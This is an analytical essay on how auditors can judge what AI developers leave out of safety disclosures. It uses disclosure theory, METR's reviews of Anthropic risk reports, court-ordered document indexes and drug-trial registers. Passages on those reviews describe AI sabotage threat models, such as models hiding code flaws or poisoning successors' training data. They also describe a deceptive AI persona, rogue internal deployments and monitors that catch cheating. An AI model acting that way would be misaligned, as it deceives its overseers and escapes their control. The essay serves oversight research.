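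When managers clearly have the information, Smith considers the costs of disclosure a more likely explanation for silence. This is the case, for example, when companies redact contracts that they have to file with the US securities regulator. An AI developer must know roughly how much computing power it used to train a model, so an auditor shouldn't attribute silence about this to ignorance.

Developers sometimes have good reasons not to publish evidence. A transcript of a model giving advice on weapons could help someone cause harm, and publishing test questions may spoil the test. An auditor can largely address these concerns by promising confidentiality or by reading the material on the developer's premises. If the developer still won't show it, the auditor has more reason to suspect the result.

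Smith notes a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on what is disclosed. For dangerous abilities, the risk of disclosure probably does depend on the result, because a transcript in which the AI succeeds is riskier to share than one in which it fails. A developer may therefore have a legitimate safety reason to withhold the same results that it would like to hide for a bad reason.

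An auditor should be wary of treating a few admitted failures as a sign that the developer has admitted them all. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that firms may systematically disclose unfavourable news when readers are uncertain about the costs of disclosure.

### How people interpret silence in practice

Unravelling requires readers to be very suspicious, and laboratory experiments suggest that many people aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver. They also asked players about their beliefs to find out why they acted as they did.

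Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld.

In a game of this kind, the private information might be a number from 1 to 5 that the receiver has to guess, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher. In theory, the receiver should treat silence as a 1. A receiver who draws no conclusion from silence guesses 3, the average of the five numbers. A sender with a 2 then does better to say nothing. If senders withhold both 1s and 2s, the withheld numbers average 1.5, so a guess of 3 is twice as high as it should be.

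The finding about feedback is worrying for auditors. A player who learns the hidden number at the end of a round can be more careful in the next, but an auditor may never learn what a developer withheld and could go on making the same mistake for years. Before reading a disclosure, an auditor would probably benefit from writing down which results the developer might have and how likely each one is. The auditor could then work out what to infer from silence instead of relying on instinct.

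Students or volunteers in a laboratory may not behave like company managers, so field evidence matters too. Smith describes a 2021 study by Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina of conference calls where managers take questions about their companies. Managers sometimes refused to answer questions that asked for amounts of money, places or times, which the researchers thought was because they were reluctant to reveal commercially valuable information. These refusals are easier to interpret than a gap in a report, because everyone on the call heard the question. An auditor gets a similar benefit from asking, "Did you run this test, and when?", because a developer can't ignore a direct question as easily as it can leave a test out of a report unnoticed.

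Other field evidence suggests that companies are more open than standard models of voluntary disclosure predict. Smith also reports that Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) found that these models couldn't explain how often managers forecast bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits if they delay. AI developers could have similar motives. Anthropic admitted that it had not measured how well it screened training environments, which is hard to explain if it wanted only to make the best possible impression on the day it published.

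### The incentive not to test

Requiring developers to disclose every result would not fully solve the problem of silence, because a developer can avoid having bad results by not running tests.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run a test whose result could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If it must disclose the result, the auditor's estimate will average 0.5 after the test, the same as without it. Testing doesn't raise the estimate on average, so even a small cost is a reason to skip it. If the developer may stay silent and the auditor believes that p is 0.5, the auditor will estimate 0.414 if it hears nothing. The developer can run the test, disclose any result above 0.414 and hide anything lower. The auditor's estimate will then average 0.586, so being allowed to hide a bad result gives the developer a reason to test.

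Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argued that manufacturers learn more about the risks of their products when they can keep quiet about what they find. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers if firms' knowledge is fixed, but society could be better off with voluntary disclosure because of this extra learning. Polinsky and Shavell's 2006 working paper of the same title found that this also holds if firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the two rules are equivalent because firms no longer care whether they reveal a risk. That equivalence may not carry over to the worst AI accidents, since a developer cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

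More testing isn't always better. A test that helps engineers fix a dangerous fault has social value, but running a benchmark 20 times to get one impressive score does not. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) distinguished information that can raise the value of something from information that only provides advance knowledge. Shavell concluded that people acquire too much information when disclosure is voluntary, and favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers.

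Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure is weaker if the seller already knows more than the buyer before investigating, as AI developers usually do. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best possible outcome in that case. Engineers who have worked with a model for months may suspect that it would fail a certain test, and a duty to disclose the result gives the company a reason not to run the test.

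Proof that a test took place could discourage testing in the same way, because it pressures the developer to disclose the result. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) finds that when gathering evidence is costly, letting outsiders watch allows the sender to commit to gathering less, and that the same is true in Dye's setting. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a 2009 model by Henry in which a sender may do more research when nobody can see how much it does, to counter suspicion that it is being selective. But *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* assumes that the sender cannot hide evidence, and acknowledges that visible testing might be better when the sender can. AI developers can hide evidence, so this isn't a strong argument against keeping logs.

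The incentive applies to records as well as tests. Managers who expect an auditor to read their messages can discuss a worrying result by phone. An engineer can read a few alarming transcripts and stop before calculating a score. Employees then know something the company has no record of, and a rule that applies only to documents won't require the company to disclose it.

A duty to test answers much of this objection. If a law requires developers to run a certain test before release and report the result, a missing result is a breach whatever the reason, even if the developer never ran the test. The law would also have to say which version of the model to test, how hard to try and how long to keep the transcripts. Otherwise a developer could make a half-hearted attempt to get dangerous advice from the model and truthfully report that the attempt failed.

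No law can require a test that nobody has thought of. Curious staff often discover new dangers by trying something unplanned, and compulsory disclosure might discourage them. It seems sensible to require both testing and publication for well-understood dangers, while letting auditors see exploratory work in confidence. The developer would still have some reason to avoid looking for new dangers, but less than if it had to publish every odd result.

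### How well the theory fits AI developers

The premise that developers can't lie is fairly realistic where an auditor can rerun a test, but less so where the result depends on human judgement or on a model that no longer exists. Written representations help in those cases because they replace an omission with a claim that someone may later prove false. Courts can also draw conclusions from withheld evidence, which gives a developer another reason not to rely on silence.

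Auditors and developers deal with each other repeatedly, unlike Grossman's buyer and seller. A developer that expects another audit next year has more to lose if someone discovers what it hid, so the theory may be too pessimistic in this respect.

Dye's model assumes that whether a result exists has nothing to do with how good it is, and this assumption fits AI testing less well. A team may abandon a test after worrying results in the first hour, so that the missing final score is itself a bad sign. Another team may test a model more heavily because it is already worried. The auditor therefore can't simply take p from the share of developers that normally run a test.

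A developer also has more than one audience. A high score on a hacking test may impress customers but alarm a regulator, and it may show rivals what is possible. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) observe in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that research on disclosure has neglected whom firms choose to tell. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news may prompt another party to take an action that harms the firm. In some outcomes of that model, the firm discloses only moderate results. Silence about a hacking test could similarly mean that the score was either very low or very high.

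Silence is also harder to interpret when there is no agreed scale from bad to good. A model that rarely refuses requests may please a security researcher and worry a parent. Hotz and Xiao found in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several qualities and customers want different things, a firm may reveal nothing about a product, good or bad, even if disclosure is free. An auditor can conclude more from silence on a narrow question, such as whether the model crossed a danger threshold that the developer set in advance, because it is clear which answer is worse.

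The theory fits worst when the auditor has never thought of the test. An auditor using Dye's model has a particular result in mind and is unsure whether it exists. It can't assign a probability to a danger it hasn't imagined, and it won't notice that the disclosure omits that danger. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) presents a model in which some consumers don't know that a product might have a certain harmful effect. The more such consumers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose the effect, because the firm has no interest in telling people about a problem they would never have suspected.

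## Disclosure curated by the developer

An auditor can avoid guessing from a developer's silence by starting with curated disclosure, the evidence that the developer chooses to share. The reviews METR has published since 2025 illustrate what an auditor can do with this evidence.

### From system cards to document folders

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and safety testing. The developer decides which tests to include, and may also influence what outsiders contribute. When METR (2026) assessed the ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 to do AI research, it worked mainly from material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved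 the final text for the system card. An auditor can't tell from the 212 scores how many other benchmarks the developer ran.

In a risk report, a developer states how likely its models are to cause a certain kind of catastrophe and gives its reasons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long. Anthropic gives the reviewer a private version of its reports and publishes a version with some passages removed. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

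Auditors can also send the developer a questionnaire. METR uses one, which it calls an assurance checklist, to ask the developer to confirm the assumptions that METR's conclusions depend on. For example, an auditor who reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating has to assume that the developer didn't train the model to keep such signs out of it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used the checklist with OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, although that confidence depended on the answers being true.

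Finally, a developer can put together a folder of existing documents. Employees usually wrote these for their colleagues, so they may be franker than a report written for outsiders. But the developer decides which ones to include.

### How a review proceeds

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how these forms combine. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data.

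Anthropic began by sharing drafts of its report, with and without the planned redactions. It also shared a folder with a critical review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a company threshold for autonomy. Early on, METR also asked Anthropic to complete the assurance checklist.

METR then asked for more detail about points in the documents and answers. It asked how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors, and what had happened with a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early snapshots of the model. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others in calls. Most of these questions depended on what Anthropic had already disclosed, but an auditor could ask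 any developer about whistleblowing without first reading its documents.

Both documents were revised. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one lists 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, and METR had found a few new ones.

METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found them small and reasonable on the whole. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that nobody had cut anything else from the private version. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described some redacted evidence about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models.

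METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious.

METR also called the evidence "reasonably complete", but in a narrower sense than financial auditors use. It meant that there were few places where a little more information or investigation from Anthropic could have significantly changed METR's opinion. This judgement concerns gaps that a reviewer can see in an argument. The developer in the invented case could pass this test with its 382 evaluations, because a reader of those would see no gap.

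### Four reviews in 2026

By March 2026, METR was asking many more questions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave METR the private version of its report, which included five passages it had removed from the public version.

One of these answers concerned an automated scan that Anthropic had used to check whether its training environments encouraged the model to seek power. METR had rated the information about this scan a significant issue. Anthropic then sent more results and said the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments. Its staff had done a basic check of those environments and found them no more worrying than the rest, so METR downgraded the issue to minor. Another answer concerned a test of how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed.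 Anthropic said the test had some flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that test but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the other tests.

METR says that it learned various things in this correspondence that the public report doesn't reflect, and that it didn't review whether Anthropic should have included each of them. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR also knew of some misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

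In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report, from February. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Much of its evidence came from a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer, a mistake nobody could have spotted from the totals alone.

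METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because there were no public reports of the model automating a key field. The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence, since many people outside Anthropic were using the model and had no reason to keep such a discovery quiet. METR published two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that allowed for Anthropic's expected corrections, and recommended the first to readers. That recommendation seems right, because if a developer can repair its argument before the review is published, readers never find out how weak the original argument was.

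METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust.

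The exercise covered whole companies and internal models, so it was less prone to portfolio blindness than a review of one public product, though a company could still have chosen not to disclose a model.

The October 2026 review had access to much less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August and called their work "relatively lightweight". METR had taken on the review before Anthropic announced that it would give outside evaluators wider access. A reviewer with only the internal report can still find invalid steps in the argument and evidence too weak for the conclusion. But if the report states that a monitor catches 95 per cent of bad actions, the reviewer has no logs or raw results to check that figure against.

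### What Anthropic said about a twofold speed-up

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered another section of the same August report. This time METR had the private version and extensive other data, which it obtained during eleven weeks inside the company.

The section deals with how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from other causes such as more computing power.

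According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company didn't yet believe it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

The consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. In the public version, Anthropic said that research was faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

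METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe the result as roughly two instead of less than two. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

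In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already met it.

### Comparing the two versions

The public sentence may well have been accurate, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it left out the company's uncertainty. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 1.9 and it thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. If it tells the public "not yet 2", it omits that chance, which matters a great deal if exceeding 2 is supposed to lead to extra precautions.

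A difference of 0.03 is also much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR's main estimate, published in November and based on benchmark scores since October 2025, was a 1.9-times acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. With a range that wide, an estimate of 1.97 is little evidence that the true figure is below 2.

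An auditor with both versions can look for changes in confidence as well as missing passages. The public can see from a black bar that text was removed, but if a developer writes "not yet" in one version and "plausibly" in the other, nothing in the public version shows that a different wording exists. The auditor can compare the two wordings of each main claim and ask whether a reader of the public version would reach a different decision.

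An auditor can also compare successive drafts to see what the developer changed after criticism. METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. An auditor could also ask for drafts written before it was involved, which might show that a manager removed an engineer's warning.

None of these comparisons can reveal information that is missing from both versions. If the developer in the invented case had also left the 18 evaluations out of its private report, the two reports would match. The private version is franker, but it was also written for a reader and may still leave out much of what the developer knows.

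### Control over what the auditor publishes

The developer chooses which evidence to hand over, and it usually also has some control over the auditor's report. The terms of that control varied a good deal in 2026, even for the same auditor.

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What readers could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact non-public information about itself, or leave before approving any; it could not veto the report | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
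| Summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card, September | Review and edit the text | That METR wrote the first draft and approved the final one |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | That Anthropic redacted nothing and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
| Review of the automated research section, November | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |

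The most troubling of these terms for completeness is that a company could withdraw from the Frontier Risk Report for any reason, and METR had agreed not to disclose the withdrawal. Readers of such a report can't tell whether the auditor started with four companies and kept them all, or started with six and lost the two with the worst results. The 18 missing evaluations raise the same problem, with test runs instead of companies.

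METR openly describes how the companies' participation affected the text. It depends on good working relationships with developers, so it set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them favour the companies.

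Redactions had a much greater effect in the companion to the November review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A year earlier, METR had called Anthropic's redactions small.

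The public therefore sees only part of what was already a selection. Readers of a company's accounts don't see the auditor's evidence either, but a regulator can inspect the financial auditor's work. METR has no such regulator, so readers of its assessment have to trust METR.

### The objection that the developer picks the evidence

A developer that curates its own disclosure can choose to show the auditor only the evidence that supports its case. For example, the hypothetical developer could take part in every step of METR's 2025 procedure and truthfully answer two dozen questions about other topics without revealing the 18 evaluations.

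METR doesn't claim that its methods would prevent this. It says that the pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. An auditor that depends on a developer's goodwill also has a reason to avoid the questions most likely to end the relationship. Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

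But some of the documents and answers that Anthropic chose to give METR were unflattering. They included the failed scans, the flawed test and the more doubtful wording about the twofold speed-up. The public August report was also damaging in places. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic admitted that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had been off for these chats for eleven months. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but would not have expected Anthropic to tell readers about all of them. He thought better of the company as a result, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

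The theory of selective disclosure suggests that a few admitted failures don't prove that a developer has admitted them all. They are evidence against the idea that it hides every unfavourable fact, and they make it more likely that any remaining gap comes from an honest mistake or a badly organised archive. If the developer is trying to be honest, an auditor who asks persistent questions can learn a good deal from curated disclosure. An auditor who suspects that the developer is deliberately concealing a single decisive result should give curated disclosure very little weight.

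### Why auditors still use it

Reviews based on curated disclosure take little enough work that they can be done often. Three people could write the October review from a single document, and METR's own tests of Mythos 5.1 took ten business days of access. If every review required a full search of a developer's records, there would be far fewer reviews, and some models would be released without outside scrutiny.

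Leaks are also less likely when the developer shares less. A folder of 30 documents contains fewer trade secrets and dangerous details than a company's entire archive, and the developer knows exactly what the auditor has seen. This probably makes developers more willing to include sensitive documents. But a developer can also use the risk of leaks as an excuse to withhold a document that the auditor could read on the company's premises.

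The developer's specialists can also explain what the evidence means. In the March review, METR had criticised Anthropic for not investigating why Opus 4.6 had become more willing to help with AI safety research. METR dropped the criticism after Anthropic privately explained the cause. An outsider searching the training records alone might have spent weeks looking for the cause, or settled on the wrong one. But a developer's explanations can mislead, so it helps to ask for the data behind them.

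An auditor can ask every company the same questions. METR's checklist for Anthropic in 2025 was similar to the one it had used for GPT-5, and the March 2026 review judged redactions by the same four criteria as the pilot. With a fixed list, a developer can't easily steer the auditor away from an awkward subject, and a refusal stands out if competitors have answered. Much of this advantage disappears when the auditor avoids comparing companies in public, as METR did in the Frontier Risk Report.

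A standard list also lets auditors use what they learn from one developer to question others. After Anthropic disclosed that its scan had failed on 4 per cent of environments, METR could ask every developer what share of its own scans had failed. Auditors should also use the list to ask how many evaluations the developer ran on a model, since the invented developer would then have to answer 400 or put a false number in writing.

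## Indexes of what a developer holds

If a developer says it ran 400 evaluations on a model, an auditor with records of 382 knows that 18 are missing, but not which ones or what they tested. An index would describe each evaluation in a line or two, such as "sabotage test, run on 12 March, finished, results with the evaluations team", without the prompts, transcripts or scores. The auditor could then identify the missing evaluations and ask for specific ones. The developer could share the index before agreeing to share any of the records it lists, but even if it refused to hand over a result, it could no longer deny that it ran the test.

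Courts have ordered lists like this for decades, because people who sue for documents face much the same problem as an auditor.

### The Vaughn index

In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a records request from Robert Vaughn, a law professor studying the US Civil Service Commission. He had asked for the commission's evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, and the commission claimed three exemptions for the whole set. Its only evidence about the contents was an official's sworn statement that the law didn't require disclosure. The trial court accepted this.

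The appeals court sent the case back because Vaughn couldn't dispute the government's description of documents that only the government had read. A judge could read them in private, but they probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and nobody would be there to argue for disclosure. The judges also thought the existing procedure rewarded secrecy, because an agency could claim exemptions for a large number of documents, show the court a few pages that clearly qualified, and hope that nobody had time to check the rest.

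The court therefore told the government to divide the documents into manageable parts and justify withholding each part, without revealing the secrets. The resulting list is now known as a Vaughn index. The agency has to write it because the law requires the agency to prove that an exemption applies. In a 1979 case brought by the Church of Scientology, the D.C. Circuit described it as an index of all the material withheld.

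According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, judges look at whether an index serves its purpose, not at its format, and they often order a more detailed one if it falls short. In 2008 a court made the Treasury rewrite an index because its descriptions were too broad and its reasons for withholding merely repeated the statute. Some agencies save work by explaining each type of reason once, giving it a code, and marking the relevant code on each document, according to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*.

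A more serious weakness is that the agency can list only what its search found. Courts presume that the agency searched in good faith, and a requester's suspicion that more documents exist won't overturn that presumption. In a 2003 case in the guide, even gaps in the files' serial numbers weren't enough. An AI auditor shouldn't be so trusting, since a missing job number is a good reason to ask about it. Courts do doubt a search when the gap is more obvious. In 2021 a judge questioned an Interior Department search that had found no notes, drafts or top-level messages about writing an official order. An auditor might be equally doubtful if a developer had a signed decision to release a model but no record of anyone discussing it.

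### Privilege logs

In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but either side may withhold privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. A side that withholds documents must list them in a privilege log. The federal rule, which the law firm Finnegan quotes, requires a description that lets the other side "assess the claim" of privilege without revealing the protected information.

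The rule doesn't specify how much detail this takes. Another law firm, Reed Smith, notes in *it has been a privilege* that the rules never mention logs that describe documents one by one, although opponents usually expect them. In 1993 the rule's drafters thought that listing dates, names and subjects might be appropriate for a few items but too burdensome for many. Berman (2026), in *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26*, counts at least five kinds of log. These include metadata logs, which software can fill with details such as each file's date and author, and categorical logs, which describe documents in groups.

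A categorical log from the developer in the invented case might contain the line "misconfigured evaluations, 18 items". The auditor would learn how many runs the developer had set aside and why, but couldn't challenge the label for any particular run. AAJ (2024), an American association of trial lawyers, objected that in cases with few privileged documents a categorical log could deny plaintiffs key documents that weren't privileged. The association has an interest in fuller logs, but a categorical log could easily deny an AI auditor key evidence in the same way.

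Logs also fail when they arrive too late for anyone to dispute them. The Supreme Court (2025) adopted amendments under which the parties' plan for exchanging evidence must include their views on when and how to prepare logs. The drafters recommended handing over documents and descriptions in stages so that a judge can settle disputes early. An AI auditor should likewise get the index before agreeing on the audit's scope.

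Berman warns that a litigant may lose its privilege if its log is late or vague, which gives lawyers a strong reason to produce a detailed log on time. A developer in a voluntary audit faces no such penalty. A privilege log also covers only documents that the other side could otherwise have demanded. If the developer's staff had decided that the 18 evaluations were irrelevant, they would appear in neither the disclosure nor the log.

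### Data maps

A data map lists the systems where a company might hold records. For each system, it gives the contents, the custodian (the person responsible for the records) and the retention period (how long the system keeps records before deleting them). Lawyers and technical staff usually write it together to work out where to search and which records to save from deletion. An auditor can use it to find a system that nobody has searched, but it doesn't list individual records, such as a missing evaluation.

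An index of a developer's records has to be specific enough to show what a search left out. The Department of Justice describes a 2017 case in which a court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's account of a search because the agency hadn't shown that it had covered all the relevant custodians or looked at text and instant messages. In another case, the Justice Department failed to explain which databases it had searched, who had searched them and what search terms they had used. An AI developer's index would be similarly inadequate if it listed the official evaluation database but omitted the chat channel where engineers posted their early results.

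Internal auditors, who work for a company's board, keep a related list called an audit universe. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an inventory of everything in the organisation that an audit could examine. The paper builds part of one by tracing how criminals might use a model for a cyberattack and listing each point where the company could stop them, such as capability tests, output filters and incident response. An outside auditor could use this list to look for gaps in a data map. For example, if the company relies on an output filter, some system should hold the filter's error reports. The method does not help with dangers that nobody has thought to trace.

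### Antidepressant trials

People usually write privilege logs and Vaughn indexes after the records exist, when they may already know which ones are embarrassing. The best evidence on lists made in advance comes from medicine.

Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They must specify beforehand how they will collect and analyse the data, and later report the results of that analysis. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on such trials with the journal articles available to doctors. They took 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for an article on each. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, with a certified letter as the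 last step.

| FDA's view of the result | Studies | Published in line with that view | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published studies, 48 (94 per cent) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51 per cent of studies were positive. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the full set of studies, so publication had inflated it by about a third.

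A list of trials alone would have exposed the 23 unpublished studies, but not the 11 that journals presented as positive. In those 11, the measure the researchers had chosen in advance showed no significant benefit, and the article highlighted a different one. Nine of the articles omitted the original measure entirely. Turner and colleagues caught this because the FDA had recorded what each trial was supposed to measure. An index of AI evaluations therefore needs to include each evaluation's main measure and danger threshold, and the date the developer set them.

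The FDA's list didn't protect doctors by itself. For the eight older drugs, the researchers had to get paper copies of FDA reviews from colleagues who had obtained them through the Freedom of Information Act. The comparison also couldn't show whether articles were missing because companies hadn't submitted them or because journals had rejected them.

### Compliance with trial registers

Public registration became much more common after 2005, and reporting seems to have improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47 per cent), compared with 11 per cent of older negative trials by the same researchers' count. The sample is small and other things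 changed over those years, so registration may not explain all of the improvement. Six of the trials, including five of vilazodone, remained unpublished. The researchers list no public register number for any of the six, so a reader who relied on public registers could have missed them.

US law requires researchers to register certain trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the main US register listed more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, most of which, including early-stage drug trials, aren't subject to the law. The power to fine offenders dates only from a 2016 rule, according to *Assessing compliance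 to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*.

Many researchers still don't report their results. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites a study in which 29.5 per cent of trials had no disclosed results four years after they finished. It also cites evidence that some researchers left completed trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosure. But a public register at least shows which results are overdue. An AI developer could likewise leave an awkward evaluation marked "in progress" for a year, so each index entry should have an expected end date, and the auditor should ask about any evaluation whose date has passed.

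### An index for an AI developer

An index of what a developer holds would combine advance entries, like those in a trial register, with a list of systems, like the one in a data map. It would need at least eight kinds of entry, and the auditor could check most of them against an independent record.

| Kind of entry | What it should record | What the auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Dates, chips used, starting checkpoint, data and environments added or swapped | Computing bills |
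| Model versions | Parent version, later fine-tuning, saved checkpoints | Storage records |
| Evaluations planned and run | Test, main measure, threshold, model version, planned and actual dates, job number, outcome of the run (finished, crashed or abandoned) | Scheduler log; payments to outside testers |
| Incidents | Date discovered, system affected, severity, who was told | Security alerts; customer complaints |
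| Safety exceptions | Rule waived, reason, who approved it, expiry date | Changes to system settings |
| Internal deployments | Model version, teams using it, permissions, monitoring | Access logs |
| Message channels | Purpose, members, custodian, retention period | Staff accounts |
| Deletion schedules | What each system deletes and when, any suspension of deletion | Storage records |

Entries should stay in the index after the developer deletes the records they describe. Freedom-of-information law generally doesn't require agencies to explain what happened to documents they can't find. Berman mentions a court that ordered a "destruction/unavailable" log, which is a better model for an AI index. A row with a deletion date lets the auditor ask who deleted the record and whether a copy survives. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which a company's routine deletion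 removed key incident data before anyone could investigate. An auditor who had seen the deletion schedule could have asked the company to suspend it.

In the invented case, three of the entries might look like this:

| Field | Evaluation E-217 | Safety exception X-9 | Message channel C-31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Sabotage test on version 3 of the model | Permission to release version 3 without repeating E-217 | Evaluations team's chat |
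| Dates | Registered 5 March; run 12 March | Approved 20 March | In use since January |
| Status | Finished; tagged "misconfigured" | Still in force | Active |
| Custodian | Head of evaluations | Head of product | Head of evaluations |
| Retention | Five years | Five years | 90 days |
| Related entries | X-9, C-31 | E-217 | E-217 |

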